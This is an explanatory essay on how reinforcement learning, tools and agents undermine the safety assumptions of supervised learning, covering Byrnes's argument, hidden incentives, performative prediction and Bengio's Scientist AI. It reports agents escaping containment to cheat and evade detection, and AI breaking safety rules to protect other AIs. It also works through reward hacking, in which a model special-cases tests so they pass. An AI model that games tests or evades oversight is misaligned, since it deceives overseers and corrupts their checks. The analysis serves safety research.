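# Safety assumptions inherited from supervised learning, and what reinforcement learning, tools and agents did to them

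## Supervised learning, RL fine-tuning and agents: the terms and the four assumptions

Supervised learning builds a computer program from examples instead of rules. Engineers gather inputs, pair each one with the answer they want, and adjust a model until its outputs match those answers. By 2021 the method accounted for most successful uses of machine learning in industry, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The usual ways of checking an AI system developed around it, and they consist of measuring a finished model, recording the result and approving that model for use. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were first trained with a closely related method. Developers have since gone well beyond it by rewarding the models for good outputs, connecting them to tools and letting them work through long tasks as agents. Four properties of the older setting had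 given some protection against harm, mostly without anyone having to argue for it, and each later change made at least one of them harder to rely on.

### A classifier of chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Each image, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, is an input. The answer stored with it, pneumonia or no pneumonia, is its label. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. Curators coded the reports by hand at one hospital system, and software extracted the diagnosis at the other two. Some labels were surely wrong, but all of them existed before training started and the model could not change them.

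The model is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image and returns a probability of pneumonia. A loss function measures the gap between that probability and the label as a single number, where lower is better. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the patient has pneumonia and the model returns 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it returns 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss on the training images, then moves the parameter in that direction. Training repeats this over many passes through the images. Zech and colleagues stopped after three passes without improvement on a small tuning set.

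They had also set aside 20% of the patients from the two larger hospital systems for a held-out test, which is a measurement on examples kept out of training. They measured performance by AUC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model trained on both hospital systems scored 0.931 on this test.

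The parameters stay fixed after training, a condition that was strictly enforced in a trial of another medical classifier. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Before the trial, an outside company locked the software and denied the manufacturer access to it. From four photographs of each patient, the software returned one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or image quality insufficient. Across ten primary care sites with 900 participants, it detected disease in 87.2% of the people who had it and correctly reported no disease in 90.7% of those who did not. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. More recently, in August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and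 colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reported three more such trials of a competing product, with over 1,200 patients.

### What a held-out test can promise

A model's score on old X-rays is useful to a hospital only if it helps predict how the model will perform on future patients. That prediction relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that all examples, in training and in use, come independently from one unchanging distribution.

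Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out what follows. The quantity that matters is the expected loss on new cases, L, which nobody can observe. What one can observe is the average loss on held-out examples, L̂. Under the i.i.d. assumption L̂ is an unbiased estimate of L: too high on some draws, too low on others, right on average. It also becomes precise quickly. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n held-out examples,

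P(L ≥ L̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 held-out examples, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by five percentage points or more is at most e^(−5), about 0.7%. Getting this strong guarantee takes little work and no understanding of how the model works.

The bound holds under two conditions. First, the held-out examples must have played no part in choosing the model. If a team tries 100 models on the same 1,000 examples and keeps the best, the bound grows a hundredfold, to 67%, and is nearly useless. Second, the distribution must not change. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, gives the example of a car recognizer. Photographs from a short period satisfy the assumption, but photographs from several decades do not, because cars have changed. Sometimes a system's own outputs change its inputs, which is called an auto-induced distributional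 shift. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If engineers reroute traffic because of its predictions, the predictions stop being true.

The X-ray study shows how much can depend on the second condition. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Separate networks trained to identify the hospital from the image were right more than 99.9% of the time. On X-rays from the third hospital system, where knowing the hospital did not help, the pneumonia model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The held-out score was a correct estimate for the two training hospitals but not for the third system.

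### The four assumptions

Textbooks state the i.i.d. assumption, which is a statistical one. The four properties below are simpler facts about how people built and used supervised systems, and people often left them unstated.

*The answers are fixed.* The labels exist before training starts, and the model's outputs cannot change them. The model therefore seemed able to score well only by giving the stored answers. A wrong label teaches an error, but there is no grader the model could flatter or scoring program it could trick.

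*The output does nothing by itself.* A probability of pneumonia has no effect until a clinician or another program acts on it. This seemed to rule out direct damage, since any harm required a decision made elsewhere. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that "The purpose of prediction is almost always decision making." The protection was therefore always limited, because it depended on a separate decision about whether to act on the prediction. A hospital that follows every output without checking it loses that protection.

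*Each request starts from the same state.* Under this assumption, usually called stateless inference, the same fixed model answers every request and nothing carries over from earlier ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a simple case in which each example is "immediately forgotten" once processed. Statelessness seemed to rule out harm that builds up over many requests. A corrupted image could spoil one patient's result but not the next patient's, and test results from March still applied to the model in June.

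*People selected the data.* Somebody chose the hospitals, the years and the exclusions, and could look at any image. This seemed to rule out training on data that nobody would have approved, including data planted by an attacker or produced by the model itself. Selection also supports the i.i.d. assumption. *Lecture notes* (2026) for a course on the theory of feature learning call that assumption reasonable because it amounts to having a clean, well-curated dataset. In their example, a collection of cat and dog pictures no longer comes from one distribution if pictures of toads turn up in it.

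### From labels to agents

The move away from this setting took less than a decade and began with self-supervised pretraining. In this method a model trains on raw text and learns to predict a hidden part of it, such as a masked word in BERT (2018) or the next word in the GPT models. The certification paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes the method as a variation of supervised learning in which a program extracts the labels automatically. The answers are therefore still fixed, but developers no longer select each example. Because nobody has to write the labels, developers can use far more text than anyone could read, and they usually take it from the internet, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

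Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning changed the target of training. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A supervised example includes the correct answer, but in RL fine-tuning the model gets only the score, which doesn't show what the best output would have been or which part of the output earned the reward. The first widely used version based its rewards on human preferences. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and that model assigns the rewards. Researchers published the approach in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI had used it to make its InstructGPT models follow instructions. RL fine-tuning affects the assumption of fixed answers, because the reward now depends on a judge's preferences. It also affects the assumption about selection, because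 the training text is the model's own output.

Late 2024 brought rewards from programs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which an output earns a reward only if a check confirms that it is correct. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard objective. For a prompt x and an output y, training maximizes the average of

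r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from a reference version π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Each token, a word or a fragment of one, counts as an action. In mathematics the check compares the final result with a stored answer, so the result has something like a label but the reasoning before it does not. For code the check is usually a set of tests, and any program that passes them earns the reward, even if it does not do what the designers wanted. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

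Developers can apply these methods one after another. Lambert and colleagues started from a pretrained model and trained it first on written example answers, which is ordinary supervised learning, then on preferences, and finally on checkable tasks. The last stage raised their largest model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 59.9 to 67.3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

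Meanwhile, models had begun to make tool calls, which are outputs that a program executes, for example by sending an email or running code. The model still only emits text, but a surrounding program looks for text in an agreed format and carries it out. Research systems that worked this way, such as ReAct, appeared by 2022. The second assumption does not hold for these systems, because no person has to come between the output and its effect.

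An agent is a model run in a loop that chooses actions, sees their results and continues towards a goal. The sequence of actions and observations in one task is its trajectory. By 2025 companies were selling agents such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats their autonomy as a risk in itself, because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. Agents also strain the assumption about state. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The frozen model is the same at step 200 of a trajectory as at step 1, but its input now includes the first 199 steps and whatever the agent wrote to files on the way. Plaat and colleagues also see agents as a source of new training data, which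 would carry the consequences of one model's actions into the next model.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss these assumptions tend to conflate three claims: that an assumption was true of supervised systems, that it made those systems safe, and that people relied on it without saying so. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

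Whether the four assumptions are true depends on how a given system works, and supervised systems varied. The retinal classifier fits all four well, but a shop's recommendation system may not. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that what customers buy today often results from the recommendations they saw, so a model trained on purchases learns partly from the effects of an earlier model's recommendations. Its developers therefore selected the training data only to a limited extent.

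These assumptions can hold without making a model safe. All four held for the pneumonia model, but a hospital in Indiana that trusted the model's held-out score would still have overestimated how well it would perform there. The study *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found a worse problem in its models, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Fixed labels, inert outputs, stateless inference and chosen data each rule out one kind of harm, but none of them makes a model's predictions correct.

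The evidence that people rely on an assumption without stating it lies in their practices. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, call the i.i.d. requirement a cornerstone of evaluation that practitioners often treat as a footnote. Some papers state their assumptions explicitly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for example, assumes for simplicity that training ends before deployment begins. A system card, a developer's published report on a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards, may rely on the same assumption without stating it, since its test results describe the system in use only as long as that system stays as it was when tested. In the retinal trial, nobody had to assume the system stayed the same, because a contractor kept it locked.

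## Why a system trained only to predict was thought safe

Some researchers hoped that training a model only to predict would give broader protection than the four assumptions, even for models far more capable than any that existed. They reasoned that such training never rewards a model for influencing the world, so the model should have no tendency to try. Today's agents mostly don't meet the conditions this hope depended on, and experiments have since shown that a seemingly minor change to the training procedure can remove the protection.

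### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes set out the reasoning in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), an essay he labelled brainstorming. He imagined that engineers had built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above human level, entirely by self-supervised learning. He claimed that this system would not use its knowledge of the world to plan towards real-world consequences. He considered such planning the worst thing that could go wrong, but he did not claim that the system would be safe in every respect.

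The argument starts from what training optimizes. In reinforcement learning, developers train both a system's knowledge of the world and the outputs through which it acts on the world, and they judge the whole system by its results. Self-supervised learning produces little more than the knowledge. The model also outputs guesses about hidden text, but those guesses are not what people want from it. Engineers would add the useful output, such as answers to questions, after training, so training could not have shaped that output to achieve anything.

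A model trained only to predict also doesn't have to be rewarded for doing a task well. Rewarding a system for its answers is difficult because people most want answers they don't already have, and they can't score those reliably. The model might also learn to exploit the scoring, or to give answers that come true because it gave them. Predicting a hidden word largely avoids these problems because the word is already in the document.

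The last step in the argument is that gradient descent doesn't reward a model for making later files easier to predict. If it did, a clever enough model might learn to manipulate people into feeding it files full of zeros, which are easy to predict. After a wrong guess, gradient descent edits the parameters so that the updated model would have been more likely to get that particular piece of data right. The edit doesn't depend on how the guess affects later files, and developers have already chosen those files. If the model did stumble on a manipulative strategy, Byrnes argued, later updates would be as likely to discard it as to keep it.

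He believed this would hold under a list of constraints, some of them probably stricter than necessary. The table compares them with a typical agent of 2026.

| Condition in the 2019 argument | A typical agent today |
|---|---|
| The system answers questions and takes no other action | It makes tool calls that change files, accounts and websites |
| People ask only counterfactual questions that do not involve the system, such as how someone might design a better solar cell if no AGI existed | It works on real tasks, and its own output is part of the situation |
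| Developers fix the training data, and their order, before training starts | RL fine-tuning trains it on outputs that it produced itself |
| Developers lock the model after training | Its parameters usually stay fixed during a task, but its input grows with every step |
| The system asks no follow-up questions, requests no data and runs no simulations | It searches, runs tests and tries again until it finishes |
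| Engineers build the question-answering part around the existing prediction interface | RL fine-tuning trains the useful output directly |

Only the lock survives, and only in part. Byrnes's reason for expecting agents not to plan against their users therefore doesn't apply, and anyone who thinks an agent is safe needs a different reason. This does not show that agents do plan against their users.

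### His later doubts

Byrnes later moved away from the idea. He added notes to the essay saying that he had become less confident in the passage about gradient descent and that the whole direction no longer excited him. His follow-up, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), explains why. He had come to believe that AGI would probably need reinforcement learning, with a predictive model as one component of a larger system that plans and pursues rewards. Proving that component harmless, he wrote, would be "an infinitesimal step" towards proving the whole system harmless.

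The doubt about gradient descent came from a reasoning error the model might make. Suppose a model chooses its next word by imagining what would follow from each candidate and judging how plausible the result seems. It may reject a word because the consequences look unlikely, when it should have recognized that the word makes those consequences more likely. If the model's outputs affect what happens next, it is choosing them partly for their effects. Something like manipulation then appears as a by-product of a useful habit, even though training never rewarded it. In 2019 this greatly worried Byrnes, because he wanted an iron-clad guarantee. By 2021 he regarded it as one reasoning error among many, which further training would probably correct.

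The 2021 essay also made the original argument more exact by separating prediction from what Byrnes called postdiction. When developers trained GPT-3 to guess the next word of a document, someone had probably written that word years earlier, so no guess could change it. A forecast of tomorrow's share price, by contrast, might move the price. Most of what people call predictive training is postdiction, and the safety argument applies only to postdiction.

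People can break this condition without changing the training algorithm. In Byrnes's example, a model keeps learning from a stock ticker while traders secretly watch its predictions. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they dislike betting against shares. Its predictions of a rise now come true more often than its predictions of a fall, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

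The 2021 discussion left one objection unresolved. A commenter argued that training could produce a deceptive model with goals of its own, even without any incentive for deception, merely because it was the simplest model that fitted the data. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world should be simpler still and would predict equally well. The commenter answered that the ability to plan may be a by-product of the other abilities that good prediction requires. Byrnes called his position a low-confidence hunch. The objection matters because the rest of the safety argument depends on the assumption that a model will not develop behaviour that training does not reward.

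### Hidden incentives

Researchers can more easily test how much protection the choice of algorithm gives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small environments in which a learner can improve its score by changing its own future inputs, then checked which algorithms learned to do so.

Their definitions distinguish between senses of "incentive" that people usually conflate. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's score, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In ordinary supervised learning, for example, a model could always score better by memorizing the held-out test set, but developers keep the test set away from it, which hides the incentive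 without removing it.

The supervised test has no inputs at all. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers,

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

Both numbers have an average of zero. The second always has a variance of 1, while the variance of the first depends on a state s, which is either 1 or 0. When s is 0, the first number is exactly zero, so it is easy to predict. If the learner's guess for y₂ is above 0.5, s becomes 0 at the next step; otherwise it becomes 1.

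The loss is the squared error. For a number with average zero and variance v, a guess of c has an expected squared error of v + c², so guessing zero is best at any single step. Raising the guess for y₂ to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now, but removes σ² from the error on y₁ at the next step. This lowers the total error whenever σ² is larger than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that keeps its guess for y₂ just above 0.5 has about 1.25. The second learner predicts y₂ less accurately, but its guess makes y₁ easier to predict.

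Plain gradient descent passed the test because its updates depend only on the current error, not on the benefit at the next step. On average, the slope of that error with respect to the guess c is 2c, so each update moves the guess back towards zero. This supports the gradient descent part of Byrnes's argument in a harder setting than his, because here the learner's outputs changed its later data.

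Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning models that trains many copies in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, including their parameters, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Every copy still learned by gradient descent on the same squared error. Yet large populations often failed the test, and short intervals made failure more likely. A copy whose guess happens to be above 0.5 gets a y₁ that is easier to predict and scores better, so the selection step spreads it. Failures occurred even with an interval of a single step. A copy that guesses high now probably guessed high a moment ago and is already benefiting, so selection can favor it based on its current score alone.

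A second environment showed that the same behaviour can arise without selection between copies. A reinforcement learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to ignore future rewards, so it should always have defected. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the learner settled on cooperating roughly 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so it often cooperated in rounds where earlier cooperation had already raised the reward, and the algorithm wrongly attributed the higher reward to the current move.

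In all these cases the stated objective stayed the same and the behavior changed. The protection had come from a property of the learning algorithm that a developer could remove without noticing. The point also seems to apply beyond population-based training, because a company that releases several versions of a model, watches how each performs with users and keeps the best one is selecting by hand, even if every version learned from fixed labels.

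Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners rotate through several copies of the environment, moving at every step, so the learner that gets the easier data is not the one that accepted a loss to produce it. In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to near the level of the plain algorithms, with some exceptions. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still appeared up to 20% of the time.

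It did not help in their simulated news recommender. Each type of user has interests and a degree of loyalty to the service. Showing an article increases that user type's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. The recommender learns to predict which article the user will click. Across 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than the plain algorithm, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above about 60%; below that, population-based training caused less drift than the plain algorithm. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of the effect's size in real services. The threshold is worrying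 because it suggests that a weak model can pass a check that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail.

### Predictions that change their own data

Recommenders were learning from the effects of earlier recommendations long before anyone built language agents, and other predictive systems also affect what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Performative Prediction*: a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Predictions of where crime will occur change where police go. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, when they had done well because hospitals treated them more aggressively.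 If a hospital had relaxed their care because of the rating, these patients would no longer have been low-risk.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the unchanging distribution of the i.i.d. assumption with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. The quantity that matters becomes the performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the cases they apply to. Developers respond to shifting data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that appeared under the last one, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly if the loss function is well behaved and the data shift only mildly when the model changes. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never converge. When it does converge, the final model is performatively stable, meaning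 that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

A stable model need not have the lowest possible performative risk, and their coin-flip example shows why. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the outcome occurs with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The number μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The three candidate values of θ are

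- μ for a model fitted to data from before any deployment
- μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model
- μ/(1 − 2ε) for the model with the lowest performative risk

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the original model predicts 70% for cases with X = +1, but once it is in use the outcome occurs 74% of the time. Retraining moves the prediction to 74% and the outcome to 74.8%, and further retraining continues until both reach 75%. The expected squared error is then 0.1875. The model with the lowest risk instead predicts about 83%, while the outcome occurs about 77% of the time. This model is miscalibrated, but its error is lower, at about 0.183, because using it makes the outcome more likely and therefore less variable.

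In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the coin-flip example contains an incentive to steer, which ordinary retraining hides because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how a different model would have changed them. A developer can reveal the incentive by minimizing performative risk directly, and has good reason to, because doing so improves accuracy in use. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) makes the same comparison and notes that the broader effects of this choice remain poorly understood. Much of the technical work has focused on making retraining converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys this work and describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps and others that protect under-represented groups while the model converges.

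The evidence for how performativity works is stronger than the evidence for how large its effects are. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real starting dataset with a simulated reaction to the model, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a bank's own ratings raise defaults. But the mechanism alone is enough to show that, contrary to a common impression, supervised learning never guaranteed that a model's data would be independent of its outputs. Developers got that independence by collecting the data first, and they lost some of it whenever people acted on a deployed model's predictions and developers trained the next model on the outcomes.

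### The dispute over rewarding outcomes

Language models trained on existing text still had most of the protection in 2024, even after fine-tuning on human preferences. Then OpenAI released o1 and announced o3, models that reason at length before answering and whose new abilities came partly from reinforcement learning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from December 2024, argued that the move to reinforcement learning was a serious loss for safety.

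Its author's case for plain language models resembles Byrnes's. They learn to imitate human text, so training puts little pressure on them to exceed human ability. Each step only produces a plausible next word, which gives them no incentive to plan a deception. Developers can still build stronger systems by chaining many such steps together, and can read the reasoning that connects them. Rewarding correct final results changes all of this. Training then strengthens planning, because planning helps to solve hard problems. It also rewards the written reasoning, or chain of thought, for leading to the right result rather than for being honest, so the model might learn to hide useful information in text that looks like ordinary logic. The author did not object to fine-tuning on human preferences, which in this view mostly makes a model use the abilities it already has. The worry was "open-ended"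 reinforcement learning, which is meant to add new ones.

A machine learning researcher replied in the comments that reasoning models were an improvement. A long chain of thought gets better performance out of the same underlying text generator, so more of the work happens in words and less inside the network, where nobody can read it. The researcher added that developers could discourage hidden messages by paraphrasing the reasoning during training, or leave the reasoning model alone and have a separate model deal with safety. Another commenter doubted that the reasoning was so readable, arguing that the text is only a projection of a computation that remains as opaque as ever, and that a model can write a bad justification and then do the bad thing.

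The researcher agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a given model makes it riskier, and would have rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as riskier than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two sides disagreed about which comparison matters. For a fixed level of ability, the researcher preferred a weaker text generator with trained reasoning to a stronger one that reasons internally. The essay's author rejected holding ability fixed, arguing that the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability and that chains of thought do not require open-ended reinforcement learning. The researcher's comparison is the relevant one if competition will push abilities upwards anyway, and the author's is if developers can hold back.

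Another reply to the 2024 essay was that the danger was less acute because labs were rewarding correct answers to questions, not success in the real world. Its author agreed about the difference but expected it to disappear soon, and it did. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, describes "agentic training" as a standard part of how developers build leading models. In this training, models learn by trial and error to use software and deal with people. Bengio was responding to incidents close to what the essay had warned about, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

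Bengio's explanation does not fully support the essay, though. He hypothesizes that imitation is to blame as well as reinforcement learning. Models imitate text written by people with goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in it. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise suggests that imitated human drives could explain some misbehavior that serves no goal the user set, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. If that is right, plain language models were less safe than the essay assumed, and giving up reinforcement learning would not fully solve the problem.

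The incidents can't be used to separate these causes, because developers had trained the agents by both methods. A more direct test would compare a larger model trained without outcome rewards to a smaller one trained with them, where both solve the same tasks equally well. It would measure how often overseers catch misconduct in each. The researcher's argument also depends on developers keeping the reasoning readable. In 2024, commenters were already pointing to research at Meta that moved reasoning from words into the network's internal state to save steps.

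### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes deliberately returning to prediction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They suggested using it for scientific research, for work on building safer AI, and as a guardrail that estimates the harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In June 2025 Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build it. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (a system's means of acting). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

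Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the most detailed version of the argument in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They keep the core of Byrnes's proposal. Developers fix the dataset before training, the predictor carries nothing over from one query to the next, and the effects of its answers never feed back into its training. They call this last requirement consequence invariance. It also closes the gap that population-based training had opened, because developers must choose between saved versions of the model using only the fixed data, not their performance after deployment.

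Their treatment of human text goes further than Byrnes's. He had noticed that a model trained on human writing tends to predict what people would say, mistakes included, and had suggested marking some sources as reliable. Under the new proposal, software first rewrites the training data so that "X is true" and "someone claimed X" become different kinds of statement. Most text is recorded as a claim that someone made on some date. The predictor then has to explain why the person made the claim, and must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation. A document in which someone pleads not to be shut down is therefore treated as evidence about its writer, which is meant to keep the predictor from adopting the plea as its own.

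The remedy for performative prediction is to treat the release of an answer as an event whose effects the predictor can also estimate. If several answers would each come true if released, a separate program picks one by written rules that people can audit. The same program withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The central result is an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

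P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training has favored any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require the predictor to understate risk consistently over many queries, which a random error is unlikely to do. They expect C to be modest because no training signal pushes the predictor toward harm.

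The argument depends mostly on those expectations. The paper argues that C and R are small but does not measure them, and a new form of the objection that Byrnes met in 2021 applies here. If dangerous predictors share a feature that training favors, such as simplicity, C could be large even though nobody rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the model cannot put into words might escape their checks. They require the predictor to work through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent, which they expect to make sustained deception difficult, but they do not claim to have fully solved the problem. They also specify what the rewriting software must do but do not supply a finished algorithm.

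Consequence invariance may be hard for an organization to maintain. The observed effects of one predictor may enter the dataset for the next if they are treated as ordinary observations, so successive versions would still resemble the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied. But deployment outcomes must not determine which future predictors are kept, and a developer who withdraws a version because it caused trouble, then changes the design until the trouble stops, comes close to selecting predictors that way.

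A commenter on the 2024 essay observed that customers want a system that does their work, and that a simple prompt and some tools are enough to turn a capable model into an agent. The guarantees of Bengio and colleagues cover only the predictor's own hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* therefore places Scientist AI within a larger set of safeguards that includes independent verification and controls on the system as a whole.

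LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project. In November, Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) described the guardrail as still under construction. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind the safety case and lists agentic extensions of the predictor among the organization's current lines of research.

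## Fixed labels and the rewards that replaced them

A model that learns to predict existing text doesn't need a judge, because the text already contains the right answer. In RL fine-tuning, a judge has to score every attempt the model makes. Labels and rewards can both be wrong, but errors in rewards can do kinds of damage that labeling errors can't.

### Two update rules

Both methods change the parameters by following a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction that raises a quantity fastest. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model answers input x with output y. In supervised learning the dataset supplies a stored answer y*, and each update follows

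∇ log π(y* | x)

The pneumonia classifier learned by this rule, since raising the logarithm of the correct answer's probability is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss. RL fine-tuning has no y*, only a reward r(x, y) for each output that the model produces, and the update follows the average over those outputs of

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This formula takes only a few steps to derive. The average reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of π(y | x) · r(x, y). The grader's scores don't depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x). Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this sum is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the outputs the model produces. Developers often add a KL penalty. They also often subtract the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt from each attempt's reward, so that better-than-average attempts become more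 likely and the others less likely.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats supervised learning and RL fine-tuning as cases of one general problem, in which the feedback is either a loss or a reward. The formulas are similar, since each makes some output more likely. But in supervised learning that output comes from the dataset, while in RL fine-tuning it comes from the model and is weighted by the grader's score.

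Suppose the reward is r = q + e, where q(x, y) is the true quality of output y for prompt x and e(x, y) is the grader's error. The RL update then has two parts, one that makes good outputs more likely and one that makes overrated outputs more likely. The update is calculated only from the sum, so training reinforces the grader's errors as readily as quality.

In supervised learning, nothing the model does in training can make wrong labels more common. If 6% of cat pictures are randomly mislabeled as dogs, the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives each cat picture a 94% probability of being a cat, so its best guess is still right. Consistent errors do more harm, because the model learns them as if they were correct. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs affect how often the grader makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly rewards one output in a hundred, the model can learn to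 produce that kind of output every time.

### Special-casing the tests

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A model writes programs and earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes a set of tests. At first, 99% of its attempts are honest, and 30% of those pass. In the other 1%, the model special-cases the tests by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without computing them, and 95% of those attempts pass. After each round, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and retrains the model until it uses the two strategies in the same proportions as they appear in those attempts.

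The odds of special-casing start at 1 to 99. Each round multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17, because special-cased programs are that much more likely to survive selection. The table assumes that honest programs that pass really work and that the honest pass rate stays at 30%.

| Rounds of retraining | Attempts that special-case | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
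| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 36% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 15% |
| 6 | 91% | 89% | 3% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady progress. Starting with fewer cheats delays their spread only a little. If the model special-cases one attempt in 10,000 at first, it still special-cases half of them after eight rounds. Harder tasks speed up the spread. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the multiplier is 19, and special-casing grows from 1% to 78% of attempts in two rounds.

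Now suppose that the developer trains on a stored reference solution to each task. The update raises the probability of that program without using the tests or the 95% pass rate, so it doesn't encourage special-casing unless the reference solution does it. But each round of retraining in the example could also use the ordinary supervised loss, on the attempts that passed. The protection depends on where the answers come from, so a developer who trains on a model's own successful outputs loses it even though the training is still supervised.

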